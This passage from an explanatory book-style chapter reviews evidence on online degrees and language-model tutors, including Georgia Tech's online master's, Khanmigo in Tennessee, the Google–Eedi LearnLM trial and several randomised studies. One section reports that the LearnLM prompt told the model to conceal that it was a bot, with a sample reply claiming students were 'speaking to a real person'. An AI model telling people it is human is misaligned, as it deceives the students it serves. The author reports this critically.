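The best of these programs did find new students. In 2014 Georgia Tech, whose computer science department regularly ranks in the American top ten, began teaching its master's degree online on Udacity's platform, with about $4 million from AT&T. The online degree cost about $7,000, compared with $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus, and the certificate didn't mention that students had studied online. By 2016 nearly 1,700 people were starting the online program each year, more than in any other computer science master's program in the country.

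Those numbers alone don't show that the program widened access, because its students might otherwise have taken a degree elsewhere. Goodman and colleagues tested this using an arbitrary cut-off in the first admissions round. The admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades, from the highest down, and stopped at a grade average of 3.26, after finding about 500 people to admit immediately. Applicants didn't know about the cut-off, and those just above it hardly differed from those just below, so comparing the two groups is almost like a randomised trial.

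Applicants just above the line were about 20 percentage points more likely to get in, and to enrol in the program, than those just below it. The admission gap was smaller than 100 points because the officer later admitted some applicants below the line. Those just below the line were no more likely to enrol in another university, so nearly every extra place went to someone who would otherwise not have taken a degree. This is much stronger evidence about access than any count of registrations.

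Most of these students had jobs. The average online applicant was a 34-year-old American in mid-career, while the average campus applicant was a 24-year-old from abroad. Fewer than 0.2% of applicants applied to both programs. In a survey, applicants valued not having to commute or move house even more than the low price. They could already take free courses, but respondents had spent an average of only 57 hours on MOOCs in three and a half years, compared with an estimated 800 on degree programs.

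Most students also stayed, with 62% of the 2014 entrants still enrolled two years after starting. In *Meet Me in the Middle*, Joyner (2022) calls such programs "MOOC-based" degrees and points out that they combine a format notorious for dropouts with a type of qualification whose providers try hard to keep students enrolled. When Georgia Tech had examiners mark final papers without knowing which students were online, the online students did slightly better than those on campus. They may have known more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the teaching was as good, but the online degree was clearly not easier to earn.

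The program kept the recorded lectures but brought back much of what MOOCs had removed. Students had to gain admission, pay fees, meet deadlines and sit supervised exams. A teaching assistant for about every 50 students gave feedback on assignments, so each extra student did add to the cost. In one course, Jill, an assistant who answered forum questions, turned out to be a computer program. Nobody has separated the effects of these features, and admissions had already selected people with a university degree and a good record. The program is a success for working graduates, but it offers little evidence about what would help the high-school students in San Jose.

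### The companies in 2026

2U, which had long run online degrees for universities, bought edX in 2021. Accenture, a consulting firm, bought Udacity in 2024.

Coursera merged with Udemy, a large marketplace for online courses, on 11 May 2026. Walen (2026), in *Coursera Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, gives revenue for the second quarter, which included the merger, as $299 million. That was up 60% on a year earlier, but down 1% if the earlier figure also includes Udemy. Revenue reached $377 million in the third quarter, the first full one after the merger, although executives said that demand from individual customers was lower than they wanted, according to Edgeman (2026), in *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. On 10 November, Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026) reported that Coursera would cut about a tenth of its staff.

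Much of the remaining demand comes from people who want better job prospects. The head of Coursera's Asia-Pacific business told Business Standard (*AI course sign-ups remain high, micro-credentials gain traction*, 2026) that AI courses were still popular and that short qualifications were helping professionals get hired.

In July Coursera also invested $100 million in LearnVector, a new company founded by Coursera's co-founder and chairman, Andrew Ng, in return for a third of the business. *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan for AI programs to tutor people one to one, starting with office workers, adapting to each person and drilling them until they can prove they have mastered a skill. Fourteen years after it began by offering lectures to everyone, Coursera was funding the individual help that its courses had left out.

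## Tutoring in open conversation: language models

The most ambitious program Suppes described in 1966 would have let students ask questions freely, but it needed a computer that could understand a sentence. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. They can reply to typed questions in most school subjects, however the student words them.

Khan Academy introduced Khanmigo, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, in March 2023. In the talk where he showed Bloom's curves, Sal Khan said AI would give every student on the planet an amazing personal tutor. His 2024 book is subtitled *How AI will revolutionize education (and why that's a good thing)*.

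The companies that make the models have since taken up the idea, and by September 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered chatbot modes designed for learning. OpenAI is also providing a custom AI platform for upper secondary schools in Estonia, according to EdSurge's *AI Won’t Replace Educators but It Is Changing How Students Learn*. Google's researchers make more cautious claims than Khan did, but they too present AI as a way to give individual help to students who can't get a human tutor. Some of the early confidence has gone. The mathematics educator Dan Meyer wrote in *Highlights from Stanford's AI+Education Summit* that "the triumphalism of 2023 is out."

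### From a student's message to a reply

A language model starts as a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast collection of writing, adjusting it until it assigns high probabilities to the words that come next. After "The capital of Peru is", for instance, it should give "Lima" a much higher probability than "Santiago". The developers then train it further on requests and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

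This second stage produces a helpful assistant, which is not quite the same as a tutor. If a student pastes in an equation, the reply that looks most helpful is usually the solution. Designers therefore add a prompt, written instructions that the student doesn't see, asking the model to ask questions and give hints. Some also supply a worked solution so that the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Google went beyond prompting with LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model with extra training in teaching conversations.

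*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi, includes the prompt from their school trial. Their example is a student called Rose, aged 13 or 14, who has to find the value of 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* = −2. Suppose she chooses 0, probably because she thinks (−2)² is −4. A chat window opens, and she types that she got minus 8 plus 8.

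Before the model generates a message, Eedi's software assembles a prompt with the question, Rose's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and the correct working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. The prompt also includes her year group, her predicted quiz score and some sample replies. It contains rules for the model, such as to ask one question at a time, keep messages short and not give the answer.

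The model takes the prompt and Rose's message as a single text and calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Given those rules and Rose's working, the model is likely to produce something like "What do you get if you multiply −2 by −2?" The rules make the model less likely to give away the answer, but it still could. If Rose replies "4", the software sends the model the whole conversation, including her new message, because the model stores nothing between replies.

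A less attractive part of the prompt instructed the model not to reveal that it was a bot, and one sample reply to rude students said they were "speaking to a real person". The students in this trial knew that their tutors might use AI, and a human tutor checked every message, but the reply would be false without that supervision.

### What conversation adds, and what it leaves out

In the earlier example, a rule-based tutor could not explain the error of a student who turned 3(*x* + 4) = 27 into 3*x* + 7 = 27. A tutor built on a language model can ask the student where the 7 came from and respond to the answer. It can also accept a correct method that nobody wrote a rule for, but no rules guarantee that it will judge the method correctly.

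A language-model tutor can take far less time to write than a rule-based tutor such as PAT. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, built tutors for both mathematics and verbal reasoning from two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for the conversation.

However, the tutor in the Eedi trial relied heavily on material that people had already written. Eedi has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers that its writers have linked to particular misconceptions. These include about 180,000 wrong answers, far more than Crowder's programs contained, and the description of the misconception behind Rose's mistake came from this library. The LearnLM Team acknowledge that such material partly explains their results, and that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where there is often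 no single correct answer.

A language-model tutor may also lack a lasting student model. It can infer from a conversation that Rose has trouble squaring negative numbers, but that inference is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Saved notes would help, but somebody would still have to test whether they predicted what she could do next week, just as researchers can test knowledge tracing by checking how well it predicts a student's next answer. In the Eedi trial, the prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions, and one supervising tutor missed being able to greet a student she had helped before.

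### How often the tutor is wrong

Error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current tutors, but the rate still depends on the task. The LearnLM Team found five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages (0.14%), which human tutors corrected before students saw them. The search focused on drafts that the tutors had changed, so it could have missed errors that the tutors overlooked.

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* calls this rate extremely impressive but still high enough to worry about. A student working without a supervisor would see about 12 errors a year, assuming 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks of lessons. A newer model might make fewer, since Google built the LearnLM in this trial on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several versions old. But the model had the correct working in its prompt, and a tutor without it could make more.

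The AI tutors in StudentBench had to write their own practice problems and answer keys. Students disputed GPT-5.4 mini's answers most often, questioning about 11% of its answers to mathematics problems they had attempted. The students may have been wrong in many of these cases, so this is not an error rate. But inventing a problem and solving it correctly is clearly harder than checking a short hint against a supplied solution, so a low error rate on hints shouldn't reassure a school that a tutor's own problems and answers will be correct.

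### Physics at Harvard

In autumn 2023 Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested a chatbot with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life scientists. One group attended an active-learning class, where students worked together under an instructor's guidance, while the other took a parallel lesson at home with the chatbot. The groups swapped the following week. Kestin, Miller and colleagues published the trial in 2025.

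The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives the preliminary results. Students started at the same level and averaged 4.4 on the test after the chatbot lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their gain with the chatbot was about twice as large, which implies a starting score of roughly 2.8. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the chatbot.

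This was a demanding comparison, because the course's teachers had refined their classes over many years. But the pace of the lessons differed too, not only the tutor. Students at home could go at their own pace, which Kestin and Miller think was one of the advantages. A third group taking the same lesson at home from written pages, with no chatbot, could have shown how much the conversation added. Kestin and Miller had also written careful instructions for each lesson, so a student who opens an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect the same result. EdSurge reports that they cautioned that this kind of tutoring may not suit tasks "requiring complex synthesis of multiple concepts and higher-order critical thinking".

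### Supervised tutoring in five British schools

The Eedi trial took place in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The LearnLM Team randomly assigned 91 of them to receive a written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the team also randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check.

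| Share of students who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row mostly shows that students can correct an answer after discussing it with a tutor. The last row is more informative because the question was on a new topic and students had no help with it. On that question, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Its 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

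The supervisors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji. Because a qualified teacher reviewed every message, the results can't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", which is what Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* takes them to suggest. That review made the trial closer to Tutor CoPilot, a program that suggests replies to human tutors, than to a chatbot working alone.

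The supervisors' changes probably mattered more than the error count suggests. About 44% of the changes adjusted the pace of the conversation, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had had enough. One tutor described students who had the right answer, knew why it was right, and wanted to leave. Without supervision, LearnLM might have lost some of these students' attention. But the tutors also said they had learned better ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage over human tutors.

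### A chatbot that didn't choose the problems

Chatbots usually wait for a question. Angel Chung, who led a trial of a Python course in Taiwan, told The Hechinger Report (*The quest to build a better AI tutor*, 2026) that this is a weakness because "students usually don't know what they don't know." Her team therefore added a separate algorithm that chose each student's next practice problem based on the student's answers, how many times they revised their code and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot.

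*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month course with 770 students at ten high schools. All the students had the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly assigned some to problems that the algorithm chose and the others to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

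In VanLehn's terms, both groups had the same inner loop and the trial tested a better outer loop. It therefore does not measure what the chatbot added. But it suggests that a language-model tutor can benefit from the kind of student model that older systems had, and that conversations can supply useful information for that student model.

The researchers compare the gain to six to nine months of schooling, which Chung admits is "not a perfect estimate". By von Hippel's figure of two standard deviations in five years, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would be about four and a half months. Neither conversion means much for a first course in a new subject. It is also unclear why the algorithm worked. Students given the algorithm practised for about an hour per module, around twice as long as the others, and the researchers think this greater engagement produced the gain. If so, the better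 problems may have helped mainly because students kept going longer.

### An hour of preparation for the GRE

StudentBench is the largest of these trials and the only one to compare unsupervised AI tutors with individual human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues, at the company Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 people in summer 2026 for sessions on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each participant took a 27-question test and reviewed their mistakes for five minutes. They then spent an hour chatting with one of 13 AI tutors, talking with a human tutor by video call or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Finally, they took a second test with new questions.

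Participants with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than participants with a human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to treat AI and human tutors as equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than about 4.1 points. That limit is generous, at two-thirds of the AI tutor's advantage over the videos, but the result fell within it even at the edge of the margin of error, which put AI tutors 2.2 points behind. For the verbal questions alone, the researchers could not establish equivalence.

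The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, while the researchers priced an hour with a human tutor at $75. They calculate that Gemma cost 918 times less per percentage point gained, but they credit tutoring with the entire rise in scores between the two tests. Their figure of $4.81 a point for human tutors implies that students gained about 15.6 points, of which only six or seven came from tutoring, judging by the comparison with the video group. Both kinds of tutoring therefore cost more per point than the researchers report, though the AI tutor remains hundreds of times cheaper. The 7 cents covers only computing, not the cost of finding students or getting them to turn up.

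No group spent the hour only on practice problems, so some of the 6.15 points may come from practice, which a book could provide for less than 7 cents. More correct practice went with larger gains in mathematics, and students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster. These are correlations, but they suggest that a slow tutor could lose some of the benefit of a better model.

### Science revision with Medly

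The Medly platform sets practice questions for GCSEs, the exams English pupils usually take at 16, and marks written answers against the exam boards' criteria. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) independently tested it with pupils revising one topic in biology, chemistry or physics. They randomly assigned some pupils to a 30-minute Medly activity each week for four weeks. The rest had the same time to revise however they liked, without Medly.

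The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test and the comparison group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Some teachers reported that the comparison group used other revision software, so the difference is Medly's advantage over ordinary revision rather than over no revision. Von Hippel expects about the same gain from a good, intensive human tutoring program, but his figure is for a broad test, and this test covered a single topic.

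The result is less certain than its margin of error (0.18 to 0.48) suggests. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 did not take the last one, and the comparison group lost more of its members than the Medly group. If the pupils who left differed between the groups, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Harrison and colleagues call the finding preliminary and recommend repeating such short trials as the software changes.

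### Why ordinary use could be different

These trials are good evidence that language-model tutors can teach. They cover several subjects and countries, and the comparisons include good classes and human tutors. But each trial had something to keep students working or the tutor on course, and a school doesn't get that with a subscription.

| Trial | What kept students working | Time with the tutor | Final test |
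|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | A set lesson within their course | One lesson | On the content of that lesson |
| LearnLM | Chats that opened automatically in class, with a teacher checking each message | Short chats over seven weeks | The next multiple-choice questions on the platform |
| Python course | A structured course with a final exam | Five months | An exam without AI |
| StudentBench | Payment, and the exclusion of low-effort sessions | One hour | New GRE questions straight afterwards |
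| Medly | A set activity each week, in some schools during lessons | About two hours in total | Five questions on the topic they had revised |

These arrangements are reasonable for testing whether a tutor works for students who use it. They also bring the effect of being assigned a tutor close to the effect of using one, and the two can differ greatly in ordinary schools. Trials of Khanmigo in Tennessee, chatbots in Turkish schools and an AI tutor in a university course provide more evidence of what students do with fewer of these supports.

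In *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Langreo (2026) reviews the research on AI and tutoring and identifies a human tutor's involvement as a key factor in whether AI tutoring works. A program that needs a qualified teacher online whenever a student is stuck could still save money if the teacher can handle more students at once. LearnLM's supervisors thought they could handle more, but the trial was not designed to measure how many.

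The short trials could also understate what a good tutor would achieve. A student who gains a little from each session might gain a lot in a year, particularly if the tutor keeps a useful record of earlier work. Only the Python trial lasted long enough to test anything like this, and both of its groups had the chatbot.

### The Stanford review

Five favourable trials could give a misleading picture if many others had found nothing. The fullest check on this is the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which appeared on 10 November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues collected 1,686 papers on AI in education and judged that 52 of them, or 3%, provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others were not designed to test cause and effect, but among the papers added for this update, 201 reported randomised trials or similar comparisons, and only 32 passed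 the reviewers' checks.

The review has gaps of its own. Most of the papers in the collection have not been peer reviewed, and an AI model did the first screening and may have discarded some good studies. Of the 52 papers, 42 examine tools for students, and most of the new ones concern college students. Only five of the new student studies took place in American schools.

Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help students when they used it to understand something than when they used it to produce work, but that neither use helped consistently. Tools built to support learning produced gains in some trials, including a Google trial in which teachers in Sierra Leone used a Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons. In other trials, these tools did no better than written materials or ordinary online practice. Students often enjoyed the AI version more even when they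 learned no more from it.

Schwartz (2026), reporting on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, described some uses as more promising than others, with caveats for almost all of them. Meltzer (2026) wrote more bluntly in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* that most AI tools don't help students learn. That goes a little further than the review, which found mixed results and too few studies to judge most tools. Other reviews have been much more favourable, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that the large ones are deeply flawed.

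Results also conflict on whether a tutor should withhold the answer. Most designers assume that it should, and LearnLM's prompt required it. In the Turkish experiment, students who had practised with a hint-giving tutor did better on the exam than those who had used an ordinary chatbot. But when Cao and colleagues tested 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. The Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers, while Cao's hints came from the AI, so the quality of the hints may matter more than whether the tutor withholds the answer.

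In another trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle schools. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a simple mastery rule much like those in the drill programs of the 1960s. The researchers found no significant overall improvement on a later test.

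Two American studies found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI tools produce long-term gains. Schools are buying these tools anyway, and faster than researchers can establish which ones work, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*. *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to choose AI that supports human tutors over AI that replaces them.

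## How students use the machine, avoid it or get answers from it

A school can schedule time with a tutoring program, but it has much less control over what pupils do with that time. Some never open the program, while others guess or click through the hints without reading them. A pupil who just wants the homework finished may get the program to do it, and language models can do homework far better than any earlier machine. The remedies differ, since a reminder may help a pupil who forgets to log in but not one who logs in every day and guesses.

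### Gaming the system

Students could get past Pressey's questions by trying the keys in turn, and Skinner locked the lid of his disk machine partly to prevent shortcuts. Intelligent tutoring systems created new shortcuts because they offered hints on every step. A student solving 3(*x* + 4) = 27 could keep asking for hints until there was little left to work out, enter the step, and do the same on the next line. Researchers call it gaming the system when students get through exercises by guessing or by drawing out hints instead of working on the material.

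Gaming can also make the program's student model inaccurate. In the earlier example of knowledge tracing, the program treated a rule as mastered after three correct answers in a row. If it counted steps copied from hints as correct, a student could meet that standard without knowing the rule. If it counted them as wrong, it would set more problems of the same kind, which the student could also complete by copying hints.

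For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Ryan Baker and colleagues observed students using a cognitive tutor and found that gaming was much more strongly linked to poor learning than any other off-task behaviour. Among students who started with similar knowledge, those who often gamed the tutor scored substantially lower on the final test than those who never did.

This is a problem for schools because a teacher walking round the room would probably notice two students chatting before one quietly clicking through hints. But gaming may be partly a symptom of struggling, because a student who is already lost has more reason to draw out hints. Baker and colleagues thought that feeling helpless, or caring more about performance than about learning, explained gaming better than a lack of interest in the subject.

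### The 5 percent problem

Another difficulty is that very few pupils use online mathematics programs as much as the developers recommend. Laurence Holt named it in his article "The 5 Percent Problem" (2024), and Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, treats 5% as a rule of thumb for the share who do. The other 95% either don't log in at home or sit idly through the time their school sets aside.

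When so few students use a program, even a good one has a tiny average effect on the students assigned to it. If that 5% gain 0.30 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.015 standard deviations, too small for any school to notice.

The results developers report for students who use their products can also reflect advantages that keen students already had. Macmillan Learning's *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success*, for instance, reports that grades can rise significantly "when students meaningfully engage" with the company's tutor. The study covered more than 1,200 college students at 36 institutions, who chose whether to use the tutor.

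Language-model tutors have spread quickly, but students who have access to them do not always use them. The number of school pupils using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 to 700,000 in one year, according to K-12 Dive. Kirby reports in *Implementing Generative AI Tutoring at Scale* that when a large American university piloted 790 Khanmigo licences, mainly for students at risk of failing, only 17% of the students used it at least once.

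Pupils may not use an AI tutor even when time is set aside for it. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI-powered literacy platform with elementary-school pupils. Nearly half of those left to use it by themselves never did, although they had dedicated sessions for it. Pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson told the education news site Chalkbeat that the researchers "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

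### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The most detailed evidence on what pupils do with a language-model tutor in ordinary lessons comes from Hamilton County, Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial that ran in 18 middle schools there from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises. Pupils could open the tutor, Khanmigo, with one click at any time during the exercises, and it gave hints and questions instead of answers.

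The other grades continued their usual remedial work, a mixture of teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other practice software such as IXL or Zearn. The trial therefore compared one kind of practice with another.

Pupils assigned to Khan Academy practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, and those still in the remedial program reached about 45 minutes in the second year. Assemblies, test weeks, absences and cancelled sessions kept this well below the time allowed in the timetable, but it was far more than pupils normally do when practice is voluntary. The table gives the effects on a standardised test, in standard deviations.

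| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment, per school year | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Share of terms that assigned pupils spent in the remedial program | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year in the program | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The second-year effect of assignment has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the range only just excludes zero. The difference between the two years could easily be chance. Khan Academy also used the same test to choose each pupil's exercises, and results from the state examination, which has no such connection, were still to come. But the program cost only about $15 per pupil per year, so even an effect of 0.06 could be good value.

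The middle row of the table matters because pupils left the remedial program when their scores improved. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the comparison because dropping them would have removed many of those the program had helped most. They then scaled up the effect of assignment to estimate the effect of a full year in the program, which gave the 0.14.

Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 figure by scaling their results, assuming that pupils stopped benefiting once they left the program. If leavers kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. Sal Khan prefers this figure, and in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* he describes it as the gain among pupils who stayed in the program for the whole second year. He argues that it might have been higher if the most successful pupils had stayed too. But the figure does not come from comparing the pupils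 who stayed. When Oreopoulos and Low did compare only those pupils, the effect per term was 0.039, almost the same as the 0.040 for everyone, though they warn that this method is biased against the program.

The 0.14 is also an estimate of the effect of being in the sessions. It doesn't measure the effect of talking to Khanmigo more than other pupils did.

### What pupils typed

For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers matched every message to the exercise the pupil was doing at the time. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, counting clicks on suggested prompts. But the median pupil sent a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Across all pupils, 56,362 sessions included a mistake, and pupils sent no message in 47,000 of them.

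| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task message, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest group is ambiguous. A pupil who types a bare number may be making as little effort as possible, or just answering the question Khanmigo asked. Oreopoulos and Low say their data can't separate the two. The 14.5% is easier to interpret. It means only about one message in seven contained the kind of thinking a conversational tutor is supposed to draw out.

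*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) says that many pupils tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. This is plausible, and some of the messages fit it. One pupil wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that there was no point redoing a problem already marked wrong. But requests for answers are only part of the 12.6%, and among pupils still in the program, the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week from the autumn of the second year to the spring. The counts would also look the same whether pupils had given up on the chatbot or had never expected much from it.

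### Whether the AI added anything

The trial could not test whether Khanmigo brought any benefit beyond Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, because no group was randomly given Khan Academy without the AI. Oreopoulos (2026) explains in the trial's registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, that every pupil assigned to the program would get Khanmigo to give the researchers the best chance of detecting an effect of the whole package. Several reports of the trial, including Barshay's, nevertheless say that Khanmigo brought no benefit beyond the exercises.

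The claim of no extra benefit depends on a comparison with an earlier study, in which Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated that an hour of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo raised scores on the same test by 0.0047 standard deviations. The Tennessee figure was 0.0072 per hour, with a margin of error of about ±0.008. The tutor could therefore have added nothing or more than doubled the benefit of an hour's practice.

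The two groups of pupils also differed. Eames and colleagues found lower returns for weaker pupils, so we might expect the remedial pupils in Tennessee to have gained less than 0.0047 per hour, but they seem to have gained more. Oreopoulos and Low think this is because teachers supervised the practice. That is reasonable, but the AI could have helped too.

The researchers also compared pupils within the program. Pupils who mastered more skills gained more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with larger gains once the analysis adjusted for the number of skills mastered. That adjustment weakens the evidence against chatting, because if Khanmigo worked by helping pupils master skills, the adjustment would remove that benefit from the result.

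The best reason to doubt that the AI contributed much is that pupils used it so little. Like Oreopoulos and Low, I can't rule out that it contributed something.

### Khan's reassessment and the redesign

Khan had lowered his expectations before the Tennessee results came out. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat in April 2026, in an interview that WSB-TV reprinted as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said students "aren't great at asking questions well."

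Some people took this to mean that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan says he meant only that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped.

Khan Academy has since rebuilt Khanmigo. Pupils who ask for help before trying a problem now get little more than a hint and some encouragement. If they answer wrongly, Khanmigo opens automatically and offers to work through the problem with them. Khan also told Barshay that he plans to give pupils credit for correcting a mistake with Khanmigo's help.

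Nobody has published a trial of the new version. The nearest evidence comes from January 2026, when Khan Academy made the old version's chat window open by default. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. Unlike that change, the new version responds to a particular mistake, but a pupil can still ignore it.

### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

Low use was not the problem in the Turkish experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

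The blog Live in the Future reports that, during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint version scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as that group.

These increases are percentages of the control group's score, not percentage points. Since nobody can score more than 100%, a rise of 127% is possible only if the control group got about 44% or less on the practice problems. They were evidently hard to do alone, which made help very tempting.

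The result for the hint version is as important for anyone designing a tutor as the 17% fall, which gets most of the attention. Students who used the hint version scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but showed no clear advantage in the exam. A company that published only the practice scores could have made the tutor look very effective.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest in the hint version once they realised it would not give them answers. That is hard to reconcile with their practice scores, which rose more with the hint version than with the ordinary chatbot. Perhaps the hints contained enough of the reasoning for students to finish each problem without learning how to start the next one.

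### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a very different result from an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, with ChatGPT already open on the computer, and forbade the rest from using it. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so.

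Students then took a test without AI. Those who had been free to use it averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still ahead by 0.21 on a second test and by 0.24 on a new essay written without help. With 211 students, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.27, so the gains after a week are encouraging but far from certain.

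Contractor and Reyes also read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students who used AI by how they used it. They classed 61% as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Those who only had it do the work initially handed in better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The other two groups still outscored the students without AI on the test.

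This fits the common-sense view that a chatbot helps students who use it as a tutor. But if about half of the 211 students were allowed AI and 70% of that half used it, the 9% is only about seven people. The students also chose how to use it, and those who asked for an explanation may differ from those who asked for an essay.

One likely reason ordinary ChatGPT helped here but did harm in Turkey is that these students had something to gain from learning, since their payment depended partly on how well they did. The two groups spent the same amount of time on the task, so AI did not just let students finish early. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

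Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) also rewarded performance in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, a study of 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own. If free access mainly encouraged laziness, one would expect the opposite.

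### A university tutor that few students opened

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o that answered questions using materials each instructor had selected. The university tested it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without the assistant in autumn 2025.

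Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

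Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. The assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. Bartanen argues that such low use should have produced an effect close to zero.

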